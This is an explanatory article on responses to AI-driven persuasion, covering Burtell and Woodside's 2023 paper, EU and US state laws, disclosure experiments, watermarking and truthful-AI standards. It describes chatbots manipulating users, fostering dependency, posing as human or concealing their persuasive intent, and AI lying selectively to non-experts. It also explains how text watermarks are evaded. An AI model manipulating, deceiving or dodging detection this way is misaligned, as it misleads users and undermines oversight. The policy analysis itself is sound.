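# Responses to AI-driven persuasion proposed by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside

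## The 2023 paper and its doubts about a ban

*Artificial Influence*, published in March 2023 by Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, defines AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters the beliefs of its users. Both authors were at Yale University at the time. The paper surveys how chatbots and recommendation systems already influence people, then weighs four possible responses by governments and developers. Burtell, a US Navy veteran, later wrote about language models and how governments buy AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Woodside was also a fellow at CSET, then co-founded the Secure AI Project and became, according to The Intelligence Horizon's *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy*, a lead advocate for SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk from the most capable AI models.

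Burtell and Woodside drop the usual requirement that persuasion be intentional and count any change of belief, because AI systems can change people's minds when nobody meant them to. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job in 2022 was to check whether LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, used discriminatory language, and who became convinced that it was sentient. Google did not intend this, and it is hard to know what it would mean for LaMDA itself to have intended it. The broad definition is useful for describing the problem but makes it harder to write a law against it, and much of the paper's case against a ban follows from this.

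Burtell and Woodside worried most about scale. A political campaign that knocks on doors needs money and volunteers, and it reaches one household at a time. A persuasive chatbot could hold separate, tailored conversations with millions of people at once and quickly shift mass opinion. Forming relationships with users would make it more persuasive. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft's Asian arm, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its developers optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation, and by their own figures it averaged 23 per session, against nine when people text each other. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual partner asking its user about a televised debate, then casting doubt on one of the candidates in words tailored to that user. If such systems do enough of the persuading, people's beliefs will come to depend on the few who administer the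 systems, or on whatever the systems' incentives happen to favour, and nobody fully understands how the systems work.

The four responses are prohibition, clear identification of AI agents, truthful AI, and legal remedies such as liability and advertising law. Burtell and Woodside concluded that none would be completely effective. They granted that a successful prohibition would avoid all of the problems, but they doubted whether anyone could write one without unacceptable drawbacks, or enforce it.

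### The case against a total ban

A ban on AI persuasion would be hard to draft because almost anything can change a person's mind. The Thai government, for example, has supported Thai restaurants around the world in the hope that diners would think better of Thailand, and a search for persuasive speech would miss that policy. AI systems already persuade without words, as when a recommender system chooses which video comes next, and more general models will have more ways to do so. A ban on every system that might alter a belief would cover a large part of all AI. If the ban instead listed known methods, persuaders would switch to methods not on the list.

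A government could try a partial ban, which looks easier, by restricting powerful persuasive systems to a few operators it considers responsible. Burtell and Woodside thought this could cut the risk while keeping much of the benefit. But the internet is global and few countries can filter foreign traffic (China partly can), so a national rule does little against a disinformation campaign run from abroad. It may even help such a campaign, since persuasive power could shift towards states and criminals once companies lose access to the technology. An international agreement would require states to accept one another as trusted users of a tool that could influence their own citizens, and few would. A universal moratorium with real enforcement would ease that problem because nobody would have to choose trusted users, but it would still have to define what it forbids.

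This is a good argument against banning belief change as such. Since 2023, legislatures have passed much narrower bans, covering a particular technique, harm, audience or product. These bans are a fair test of whether a better definition can make a ban workable.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

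1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim at, or result in, a material distortion of behaviour. People's ability to decide in an informed way suffers appreciably, and they do something they would not otherwise have done.
4. The resulting behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

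A plausible causal link must also run from the technique through the behaviour to the harm.

The EU AI Act's ban, like Burtell and Woodside's definition, does not require anyone to intend the result. The Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques in systems meant to modify behaviour. The European Parliament added manipulation and deception, and extended the ban to systems that modify behaviour without being meant to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes these changes. The ban can still apply if a system picks up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because human raters reward them. The Commission narrows this by excluding incidental manipulation, provided the developer took suitable precautions.

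The ban is narrow mainly because it requires harm. One of the Commission's examples of what it can cover is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with suicidal behaviour among the possible consequences. The ban does not cover a companion that seems human and holds its users' attention but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, or a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It also does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as transparent, accurate and respectful of the person's freedom to decide. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission cites their size as one reason for reading the ban narrowly.

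Article 5(1)(a) avoids the breadth objection because it does not outlaw a large part of AI. But it may not cover the paper's own example, a virtual partner that undermines a candidate after a debate. Covert steering could well count as a manipulative technique, and a changed vote is a decision the user would not otherwise have made. The fourth condition, significant harm, is harder to meet. The main harms on the Commission's list are physical, psychological and financial, and damage to society is included as something that may compound them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, observes that political targeting could have a significant effect on citizens without causing "significant harm". It also finds the threshold high and parts of it highly subjective. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may read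 the article more broadly. On the present reading, though, the political persuasion that alarmed Burtell and Woodside is probably lawful unless some more tangible injury accompanies it. The Act also excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not address the distrust between states.

### New York's twelve features

New York drew its line around an audience. Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, and from 1 January 2027 operators may not provide minors with chatbots that have any of twelve "unsafe" features. Four of the twelve, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), concern plainly dangerous output:

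- promotion of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from others or avoid seeking help
- sexually explicit material
- engagement that overrides the system's safety guardrails.

The other eight concern how a chatbot gains trust. It may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of feeling. It may not imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer "personal opinions" or emotional appeals, flatter, or bring up the user's emotions unprompted. It may not use personal information the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. It may not deceive minors about being a machine. The last lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors.

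This addresses the dangers in the 2023 paper much more closely than the European ban does. The twelve-hour limit directly restricts personalisation, and the rules on relationships and emotional appeals limit the trust that builds up over many conversations. The text sets no harm threshold for these features. Read literally, it makes a single flattering reply a violation, which can cost an operator up to $25,000.

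The law's breadth is again a problem. It covers any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes general assistants as well as companion chatbots. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written in response to an earlier draft, the Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would cover homework tutors, coding assistants and shopping tools. The final text exempts customer service, internal business systems, and research or technical tools that cannot respond on other topics. It does not exempt a general chatbot helping with an essay. Telling a fifteen-year-old that the second draft is better than the first could count as a personal opinion, and praising the draft could count as flattery. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot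 safety bill* that it is generally unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

Such wide wording is tolerable only because the restrictions are limited to minors, and even that limit burdens adults. An operator may offer the barred features only after checking that a user is not a minor, and under the law's default rules it can accept a user's word about their age only when the user claims to be under 18. Adults, including every voter in the state, can still use features that flatter them and remember what they confide once they pass the check.

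Hochul has also signed a ban on AI chatbot toys. According to The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026), New York will forbid their manufacture, distribution and sale for five years from 22 February 2027, over the objection of the Toy Association, which opposes moratoriums and prefers further study. Of these laws, this is the closest to the moratorium that Burtell and Woodside considered. It is comparatively easy to enforce because toys, unlike chatbots on a phone, have to be made and sold as physical goods.

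### Connecticut and the capability test

The breadth problem is clearest in a clause that commentators have attributed to Connecticut's Senate Bill 5. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, quotes a prohibition on offering an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion "is capable of" certain conduct. The list includes encouraging self-harm, engaging in romantic interaction, and putting validation of the user's beliefs ahead of factual accuracy. A language model generates text by sampling from probabilities, so developers cannot guarantee that it will never produce a particular kind of sentence. Nearly every chatbot is "capable of" nearly everything on such a list. DLA Piper therefore thought the law might effectively ban chatbots for minors.

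California's legislature passed AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reported that he did so because such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors.

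Connecticut's enacted law does not use the capability test for its rule on minors. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill on 27 May 2026, according to WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut's New Omnibus AI Law* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets an operator provide a companion to a user it knows or has reason to believe is under 18, so long as the operator has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed conduct. DLA Piper's wording apparently came from an earlier version, though Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) still described the law that way in September.

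Companies can comply with the enacted rule, which imposes a duty of care on the people who run a system, but they could hardly have complied with a capability test, which bans a type of system. The weakness of the enacted rule is that its strictness depends on industry standards, so if the whole industry is lax, the law requires little more than companies already do.

### Can a law separate persuasion from manipulation?

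Lawmakers hope these laws can forbid manipulation and leave honest persuasion alone. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) tried to define manipulation precisely in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They describe both rationally persuasive and manipulative outputs as likely to shape, reinforce or change what people do, believe or prefer. Rational persuasion does this by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation does it by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's own decision-making.

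El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who tries to get a client to exercise both by citing proven health benefits and by shaming the client about their body. An AI system could do the same, and a regulator would have to decide whether the shaming made the whole attempt manipulative despite the good evidence. Long conversations make this harder. They note that a chatbot can persuade in small steps that sometimes go unnoticed, in which case no single message need look manipulative.

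The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable persuasion is unsettled, particularly where emotion is involved. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that sound deliberation can take emotional information into account. The European Commission also allows lawful persuasion to appeal to emotions as well as reason. New York forbids chatbots to make any emotional appeals to minors. A chatbot that urges a teenager to call a grieving friend could therefore be acting lawfully in the EU but breaking the law in New York.

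Defining the technique does not by itself solve the difficulties of a ban. The European law limits its scope with a harm threshold and New York's with the age of the audience, and both limits work by exempting most AI persuasion.

Even if regulators could define and detect manipulation perfectly, a ban would remove some of the worst methods of persuasion but would not stop persuasive power from collecting in a few opaque systems, as Burtell and Woodside fear. Those systems could still persuade millions of people with true facts and decent arguments that all favored the operator's position. El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion can lead to harm when people lack important information.

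### Proliferation

Burtell and Woodside also raised an objection that applies to every kind of restriction. Capable models can proliferate beyond any regulator's reach, either because developers release them openly or because someone steals them.

In 2023, most people could not afford to train a large language model. Burtell and Woodside used OpenAI's GPT-3 as their yardstick. It probably cost millions of dollars to train, which was too much for hobbyists but within the means of many companies, nearly all governments and perhaps some well-funded terrorist groups. But they calculated that anyone could run an open model of that size, once trained, for less than $20 an hour on rented hardware, assuming eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would fit on those chips, since they take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and eight 80-gigabyte A100s hold 640.

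Theft would have the same result without the developer's consent. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in a file. Unlike stolen uranium ore or a stolen centrifuge, stolen weights can be copied any number of times and spread across the internet.

GPT-3 is now a very old model. By December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, came from Chinese developers and were some months behind the strongest closed ones. If that gap persists, restricting closed models delays access to a given level of ability by months, and it cannot withdraw models that people have already downloaded. The newer laws also do little to stop publication. Connecticut's Act exempts a developer that supplies a model to others, to the extent that the developer does not solely determine how the model reaches users. This exemption seems to cover most publishers of open weights.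 The EU's Article 5 applies to open-source systems, but a regulator still has to find whoever is running one.

This objection is much stronger against some bans than others. A company that sells a chatbot to families in New York has revenue, lawyers and an app in the app stores, and it has good reason to fear a penalty for each violation, even when open weights are available. A foreign influence operation running a downloaded model on its own machines has much less reason to obey, and Burtell and Woodside expected national rules to miss this sort of operator.

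## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

A disclosure rule is much less restrictive than a ban, since it only requires the company behind an AI system to tell people what they are talking to. Burtell and Woodside discussed this idea briefly. They thought it could help people to know which outputs came from a language model, because AI systems may behave differently from people and have different motives. They cited the European Union's 2021 proposal that AI systems identify themselves to users. But they objected that an AI may still persuade people who know that it is not human.

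Blake Lemoine is a good example of the limits of telling people that they are dealing with an AI, although Burtell and Woodside did not use him to make this point. He already knew that LaMDA was a language model, so a label would have told him nothing new, yet talking to it still convinced him that it was sentient.

Burtell and Woodside gave no data to support the objection. Since then, the EU's proposal has become law, twelve US states have passed disclosure rules, and researchers have tested whether disclosure makes an AI less persuasive.

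### What Article 50 requires

The EU's proposal became Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, meaning the companies or public bodies that develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, to build the system so that people who interact with it learn that it is an AI. The duty applies wherever the provider is based, and it covers open-source chatbots. If a developer openly publishes only a model, the duty falls on whoever turns that model into a chatbot, not on the developer.

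The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), which contains its guidelines on the article, gives the fullest explanation. People must be told about an AI system only if it can hold a two-way exchange and communicates with them directly. A customer service worker who drafts replies with an AI, reviews them properly and sends them does not have to mention it. A political campaign could presumably do the same with paid staff, but someone would have to read every message. The campaign would therefore lose much of the ability to reach many people at low cost that worried Burtell and Woodside.

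The notice must reach people no later than their first interaction with the system. Providers can choose its form, such as a banner, a chatbot's opening line, or a spoken sentence at the start of a phone call, as long as it is clear and easy to tell apart from other content. The Commission rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, watermarks that users cannot see, the word "assistant" on its own, and technical remarks such as "this system uses LLMs". A system must also identify itself whenever a user asks what it is or seems confused about it.

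Providers can skip the notice if the AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The Commission reads this exception very narrowly, limiting it to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies. A help-desk chatbot does not, and neither does a robotic pet that looks very like a real animal. It is not enough that people know chatbots exist. If children or other vulnerable people may use the system and would find its nature less obvious, the provider cannot rely on the exception at all. Nearly every consumer chatbot therefore needs a notice. (There is also an exception for law enforcement, which can cover an AI working undercover.)

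One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for systems that talk to children, systems that give financial or health advice, and companion chatbots, whose users may become emotionally attached or dependent. It also warns that too many notices can cause "banner blindness", where people ignore notices because they appear everywhere.

Under the Article 50 guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking, buying and negotiating, must disclose that they are artificial and name the person they act for. If the provider cannot predict whether an agent will deal with a human, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. Article 50(1) itself requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. Like the guidelines on manipulation, these are not binding, and the Court of Justice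 could interpret the article more narrowly.

On 20 July 2026 the European Commission approved only the content of the guidelines. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once the translations were ready. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, now describes them as adopted and offers 22 translations. It gives no adoption date and mentions no changes to the July text.

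A company that breaks Article 50 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower figure. These maximum fines are less than half those for prohibited manipulation. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The EU's AI Office has a limited role, mainly overseeing systems whose provider also built the underlying model.

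### Published text and recommender systems

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the organisations and professionals who use an AI system. They must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or the courts. Readers must be able to see the label without special tools, so the hidden marks that Article 50(2) requires do not meet this requirement.

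The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission wants the review to be substantive and to include at least fact-checking. A grammar check or a review by a second AI is not enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after an editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

This exemption is sensible for newspapers, but it also helps a well-staffed propagandist. A political party's press office could publish unlabelled AI-written articles all day if someone competent checked the facts and the party took responsibility. Article 50(4) also does not cover the private, tailored conversations that Burtell and Woodside feared most, because it applies only to text available to a fairly large public. That excludes, for example, a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

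Recommender systems are outside Article 50(1) too, because the Commission does not regard them as interacting directly with people. Burtell and Woodside count them as persuaders, citing UC Berkeley researchers who simulated a recommender system's users and found that their preferences could shift differently than they would have naturally. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their rankings. That explanation is probably more useful here than a notice that an AI is involved, since hardly anyone thinks a person is choosing their next video.

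### Companion chatbots in twelve US states

By September 2026 twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve require a clear and conspicuous notice that the user is communicating with an AI. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. (New York's is separate from its October ban on "unsafe" features for minors.)

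Some states require the notice only at the start of an interaction. Others require repeated or permanent notices in long conversations, and several have stricter rules for minors. The larger difference from Europe is which products the laws cover. Most of the twelve apply only to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over many interactions. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Every state except Hawaii, however, exempts bots used for business purposes or other narrow functions. Most of these laws would probably not cover a campaign chatbot that argues with a voter only once, while the EU would require a notice.

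Washington's law goes furthest. It requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly representing themselves as human to any user, a protection that several other states give only to minors. A banner can't solve this problem, because someone may read it on the first day and then be told by the chatbot months later, during an emotional conversation, that it is a real person. But because the law covers only express claims, it may still allow a companion chatbot to imply that it is human by reminiscing about its childhood.

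Several states also forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this to other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. Burtell and Woodside had anticipated that people might trust a model playing a mental health professional more than it deserves. A user could know that they are talking to an AI and still believe that it is qualified.

### Does the label make an AI less persuasive?

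It was not obvious in advance whether labeling an AI would make it less persuasive. Burtell and Woodside noted that people often distrust new technology but may also assume that machines are more trustworthy than humans, in which case a label could make an AI more persuasive.

Early studies found that telling people they were dealing with an AI made little difference to how persuasive it was. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) cites two of them. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling a written persuasive message as AI-generated did not reduce its effect. Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied dialogues in which language models reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and found that the dialogues worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human. The second result is a bigger problem for the case for disclosure,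 because a label would have corrected those people's mistaken belief about who they were talking to.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr then tested disclosure in live conversations with a chatbot. They recruited 1,500 UK adults online in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and then rated their support again. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. Every participant talked to the same chatbot, which had no information about which disclosure they had seen.

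| What participants saw | Participants | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure: a card before the chat and a permanent banner, with the EU's "AI generated" label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to hide its goal | 497 | 6.3 points |

The identity label had essentially no effect. The first two groups differed by 0.06 points in a statistical model that accounted for differences between the policies. Because a study can miss a difference if it is too small, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had set a margin of 3.7 points in advance, and they were able to rule out any larger difference. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. People had noticed the label, since 97.8 per cent of those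 shown it recalled it afterwards.

The label probably changed few minds because nearly all participants already knew they were talking to an AI. When asked whom they had been talking to, 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group said an AI chatbot, including those who had seen no label. Almost 30 per cent of the people without a label wrongly remembered seeing one.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, citing work by Boerman and colleagues on sponsored Facebook posts, argue that a disclosure changes people's responses when it reveals an intent they had not recognised, but has little effect when the intent is already plain. They caution that their own result does not settle whether labels help in social media feeds, where users may not know who or what wrote a post.

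### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Intent disclosure worked much better. It reduced the shift by 6.8 points compared with the identity label alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies, though the statistical method makes such agreement more likely because it pulls each estimate towards the average. People who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They did not become significantly angrier or cut the conversation short, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure.

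Rauchfleisch and Jungherr take this as evidence that rules should cover an AI's purpose as well as its identity. They point to the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. If an advertiser uses personal data for targeting, it must also explain the main criteria. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but a similar rule could.

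There are good reasons not to expect the full effect outside the experiment. The disclosure combined three pieces of information, so nobody can tell which of them caused the effect. It could well have been the instruction to conceal the goal, which is damning to read just before a conversation. A campaign that had to publish its chatbot's instructions would delete that line. The effect may also fade as people get used to such notices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested one model with one style of persuasion, on issues they chose because people had proved persuadable on them. But they also made participants stay for at least two rounds. Real voters could close the window, in which case the disclosure might protect them better than the experiment suggests.

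The experiment's design is relevant to the duty of AI agents to name the person they act for, because every participant, including those who saw no label, knew that the chatbot came from "a campaign promoting this policy". The two groups that did not see the chatbot's instructions still moved by more than 12 points. Because every group had this information, the experiment cannot measure its effect, but it suggests that naming the sponsor is not enough. People seem to need more specific information about what the chatbot will argue and how.

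Intent disclosure also depends on an honest deployer, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want it to be binding and open to audit. And it doesn't help when the persuasion is unintended. Google would have had nothing to disclose in Lemoine's case, and neither would the deployer of a general assistant that nudges millions of users towards some opinion because of a quirk in its training.

Disclosure can also hurt honest users of the technology. Participants who saw the instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health ministry that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might face the same reaction. Even with full disclosure, participants' views still moved by 6.3 points, so the 2023 objection also applies to intent disclosure, in a weaker form.

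### Reasons to require identity disclosure anyway

The evidence weighs against identity labels as a way to make chatbots less persuasive. The Commission gives other reasons for them, including protecting people from impersonation and fraud and respecting personal autonomy. It also hopes that disclosure will help people calibrate their trust, but the UK experiment offers little support for this, at least with chatbots that people already recognise as AI.

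People do not always recognise an AI when they are dealing with one. Burtell and Woodside recount that in 2022 Meta entered Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, in an online tournament against 21 humans. It came first, and the organisers revealed only afterwards that it was an AI. They also quote the chief executive of the company behind the chatbot Xiaoice, who said that users commonly suspect a real person is behind it. In both cases, people lacked a basic fact about their situation. Someone who confides in a companion every night for a year has an interest in knowing whether it is a person, even if the answer would not change any of their political opinions.

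Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make a fair point against relying too much on autonomy. On the view they adopt, covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is hidden, and an identity label doesn't reveal that purpose. But this is a reason to add intent disclosure, as they propose, not to drop the identity label.

Identity disclosure probably matters most when an AI poses as a crowd. Burtell and Woodside worried about automated astroturfing, in which fake accounts make an opinion look popular and real people drift towards it. This persuasion depends directly on people falsely believing that the accounts belong to humans. If a reader learns that 500 enthusiastic comments came from one program, the comments are no longer evidence that anyone agrees. The finding by Boissin and colleagues does not count against this, because a one-to-one conversation can persuade through its arguments, whoever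 is making them. Article 50(1) does cover social media bots that can interact with people, but the operator of a fake crowd has the strongest reason of anyone to leave the label off.

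## Detecting AI-written text and making AI truthful

Software that could recognise AI-written text might expose a fake crowd even when its operator didn't label it. Burtell and Woodside wrote that a developer such as OpenAI could offer a tool for judging whether a model wrote a given text, or hide a signature in everything its model writes. They said that attributing AI text and making AI truthful were both "far from solved". They hoped that making AI truthful would limit some of the worst persuasion.

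### How a watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues set out a simple form of hidden signature, or watermark, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). It relies on the fact that a language model usually has several reasonable choices for its next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. For each new token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next.
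2. The software puts the previous token through a fixed formula and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but anyone who knows the formula can reproduce it.
4. The software adds a small bonus to the scores of the green tokens, and the model picks its next token.

The model tends to pick a green word when several words would do equally well. The text still reads normally because the bonus for green words is too small to change the choice when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

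A detector needs the formula but not the model. It recreates the lists, counts the green tokens and works out how far the count is above what chance would produce, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If a text has 200 words, each counted as one token, and half the vocabulary is on the list, a human writer would use about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the detector finds 130, then z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than two human texts in 100,000 would score that high by chance.

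Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their detection threshold at 4, which a 200-token text reaches with about 128 green tokens. In their main test, they caught 98.4 per cent of watermarked texts of that length.

### What defeats a watermark

Short texts contain too little evidence for reliable detection. If 65 per cent of the words in a 50-word message are green, the same share as in the example above, z is only 2.1, and about one human message in 60 would score that high. Predictable text is also hard to detect because the model has few plausible words to choose from. Many of the passages that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect repeated human writing that the model had memorised.

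Light editing does not remove the watermark. If an attacker knew the lists of green tokens and changed 200 tokens in the most damaging way, a text of 1,000 green tokens would still have a z-score of about 6.3. Removing the watermark generally means changing at least a quarter of the tokens. This is tedious by hand, but a second language model can paraphrase the whole text in seconds and may leave few of the original word pairs intact.

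The last weakness matters most for propaganda. This kind of watermark is a step in the software that picks the words, not part of the model's weights, so anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines can leave it out.

OpenAI tried both methods that Burtell and Woodside mentioned. In January 2023 it released a detector that looked for typical features of AI writing, but withdrew it that July because it was not accurate enough. It also developed a text watermark but did not release it. In 2024 it explained that people could get round the watermark by rewording the text with another model, and that the tool might stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write.

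### The EU's marking rule

Developers that serve the EU no longer have that choice, because Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. The rule has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December. Jonniaux (2026) reported in *AI Act* that the later date applied to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The rule does not cover source code or systems that only help with standard editing, such as grammar checks.

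The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026, is a voluntary guide to complying with the law. The Commission lists 95 signatories to the provider section, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. It does not list xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which must still obey the law if they offer AI systems in the EU, but have to show in some other way that their marks are good enough. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic set out its plans for marking Claude's text in August, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

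Under the Code, most content needs two kinds of mark, such as a watermark and digitally signed metadata. Free-form text needs only one because it cannot carry metadata. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark. Watermarks are hard to detect reliably in text that short, but few social media comments are longer. Someone could therefore use a fully compliant chatbot to write comments for many fake accounts without any of them being marked.

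Providers must also offer a detector, normally for free. By 2 February 2027 their detectors must work together, so that people do not have to try each company's tool in turn. Ordinary readers may still get little use from these detectors for text. PLMJ, another law firm, says that the Code treats watermark detection in free-form text as one of the less reliable methods and restricts access to specialists. Detecting AI content after someone has removed the mark is optional for now because, as Paul Weiss explains, the available tools do not meet the Act's quality requirements. In late 2026, the rules can help specialists identify long, lightly edited texts from companies that cooperate, but they do much less about operators who want to hide.

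### What "truthful AI" means

Even perfect detection would only show whether an AI wrote a text, and an AI can mislead people who know it is an AI. The third response in the 2023 paper is therefore to require AI systems to be truthful or honest, and to enforce this by technical means. Burtell and Woodside took their framework from *Truthful AI* by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021).

An AI is truthful if its statements match reality, and honest if they match what the AI itself believes. "Belief" here means whatever we would have to attribute to the system to predict its behaviour. An AI that repeats an error it learned in training may be honest, but it is not truthful. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as the main standard because outsiders can check a statement against the world without working out what the system believes. They also saw a loophole in honesty, since a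 system that training rewards both for saying something false and for being honest can do both by coming to believe the falsehood.

Burtell and Woodside distinguished two versions of truthfulness. A broadly truthful AI does not lie, does not use true statements to mislead, is clear and informative, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. A narrowly truthful AI only has to avoid stating falsehoods. They thought the broad version was probably more desirable and the narrow one more feasible.

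Even the narrow version has to allow for incomplete knowledge. Evans and colleagues proposed a ban on "negligent suspected-falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the AI could feasibly have recognised this. A chatbot would break the rule by saying that vaccines contain microchips, but not by repeating a well-supported medical finding that later research overturned. The rule would apply regardless of why the AI made the statement, so it could cover the unintended persuasion that concerned Burtell and Woodside.

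There are two ways to enforce such a standard. One is certification, which means checking how a system was developed and whether it is likely to be truthful. The other is adjudication, which means checking particular statements after the system has made them. Both depend on someone having the authority to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture that authority and use it for censorship or propaganda. They also pointed out that a chatbot could tell experts the truth and lie to the people who know least about a subject. Adjudicators might then never hear about the lies, because those people would not know to complain.

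### The limits that Burtell and Woodside saw

As AI systems become more capable, humans will find it harder to check the systems' claims. Burtell and Woodside thought people might then have to trust a system's training, or trust other AI systems to evaluate it. Training for honesty could help, but it could also reward self-deception, or produce systems whose lies are harder to detect because the systems are harder to interpret.

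Commercial pressure alone will not make AI truthful. A company has good reason to stop its chatbot from stating obvious falsehoods, which make the product look unreliable, but less reason to worry about plausible ones that users are unlikely to catch.

Some falsehoods are also useful. Burtell and Woodside mention fiction, white lies, and psychiatrists who lie to patients to stop them from hurting themselves or others. Fiction seems the easiest to exempt, since readers don't normally take a story as a factual claim. Narrow truthfulness lets an AI stay silent, which would remove the need for many white lies. The psychiatrist is a harder case, because refusing to answer may reveal what the psychiatrist wanted to hide.

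### More persuasive models were less accurate

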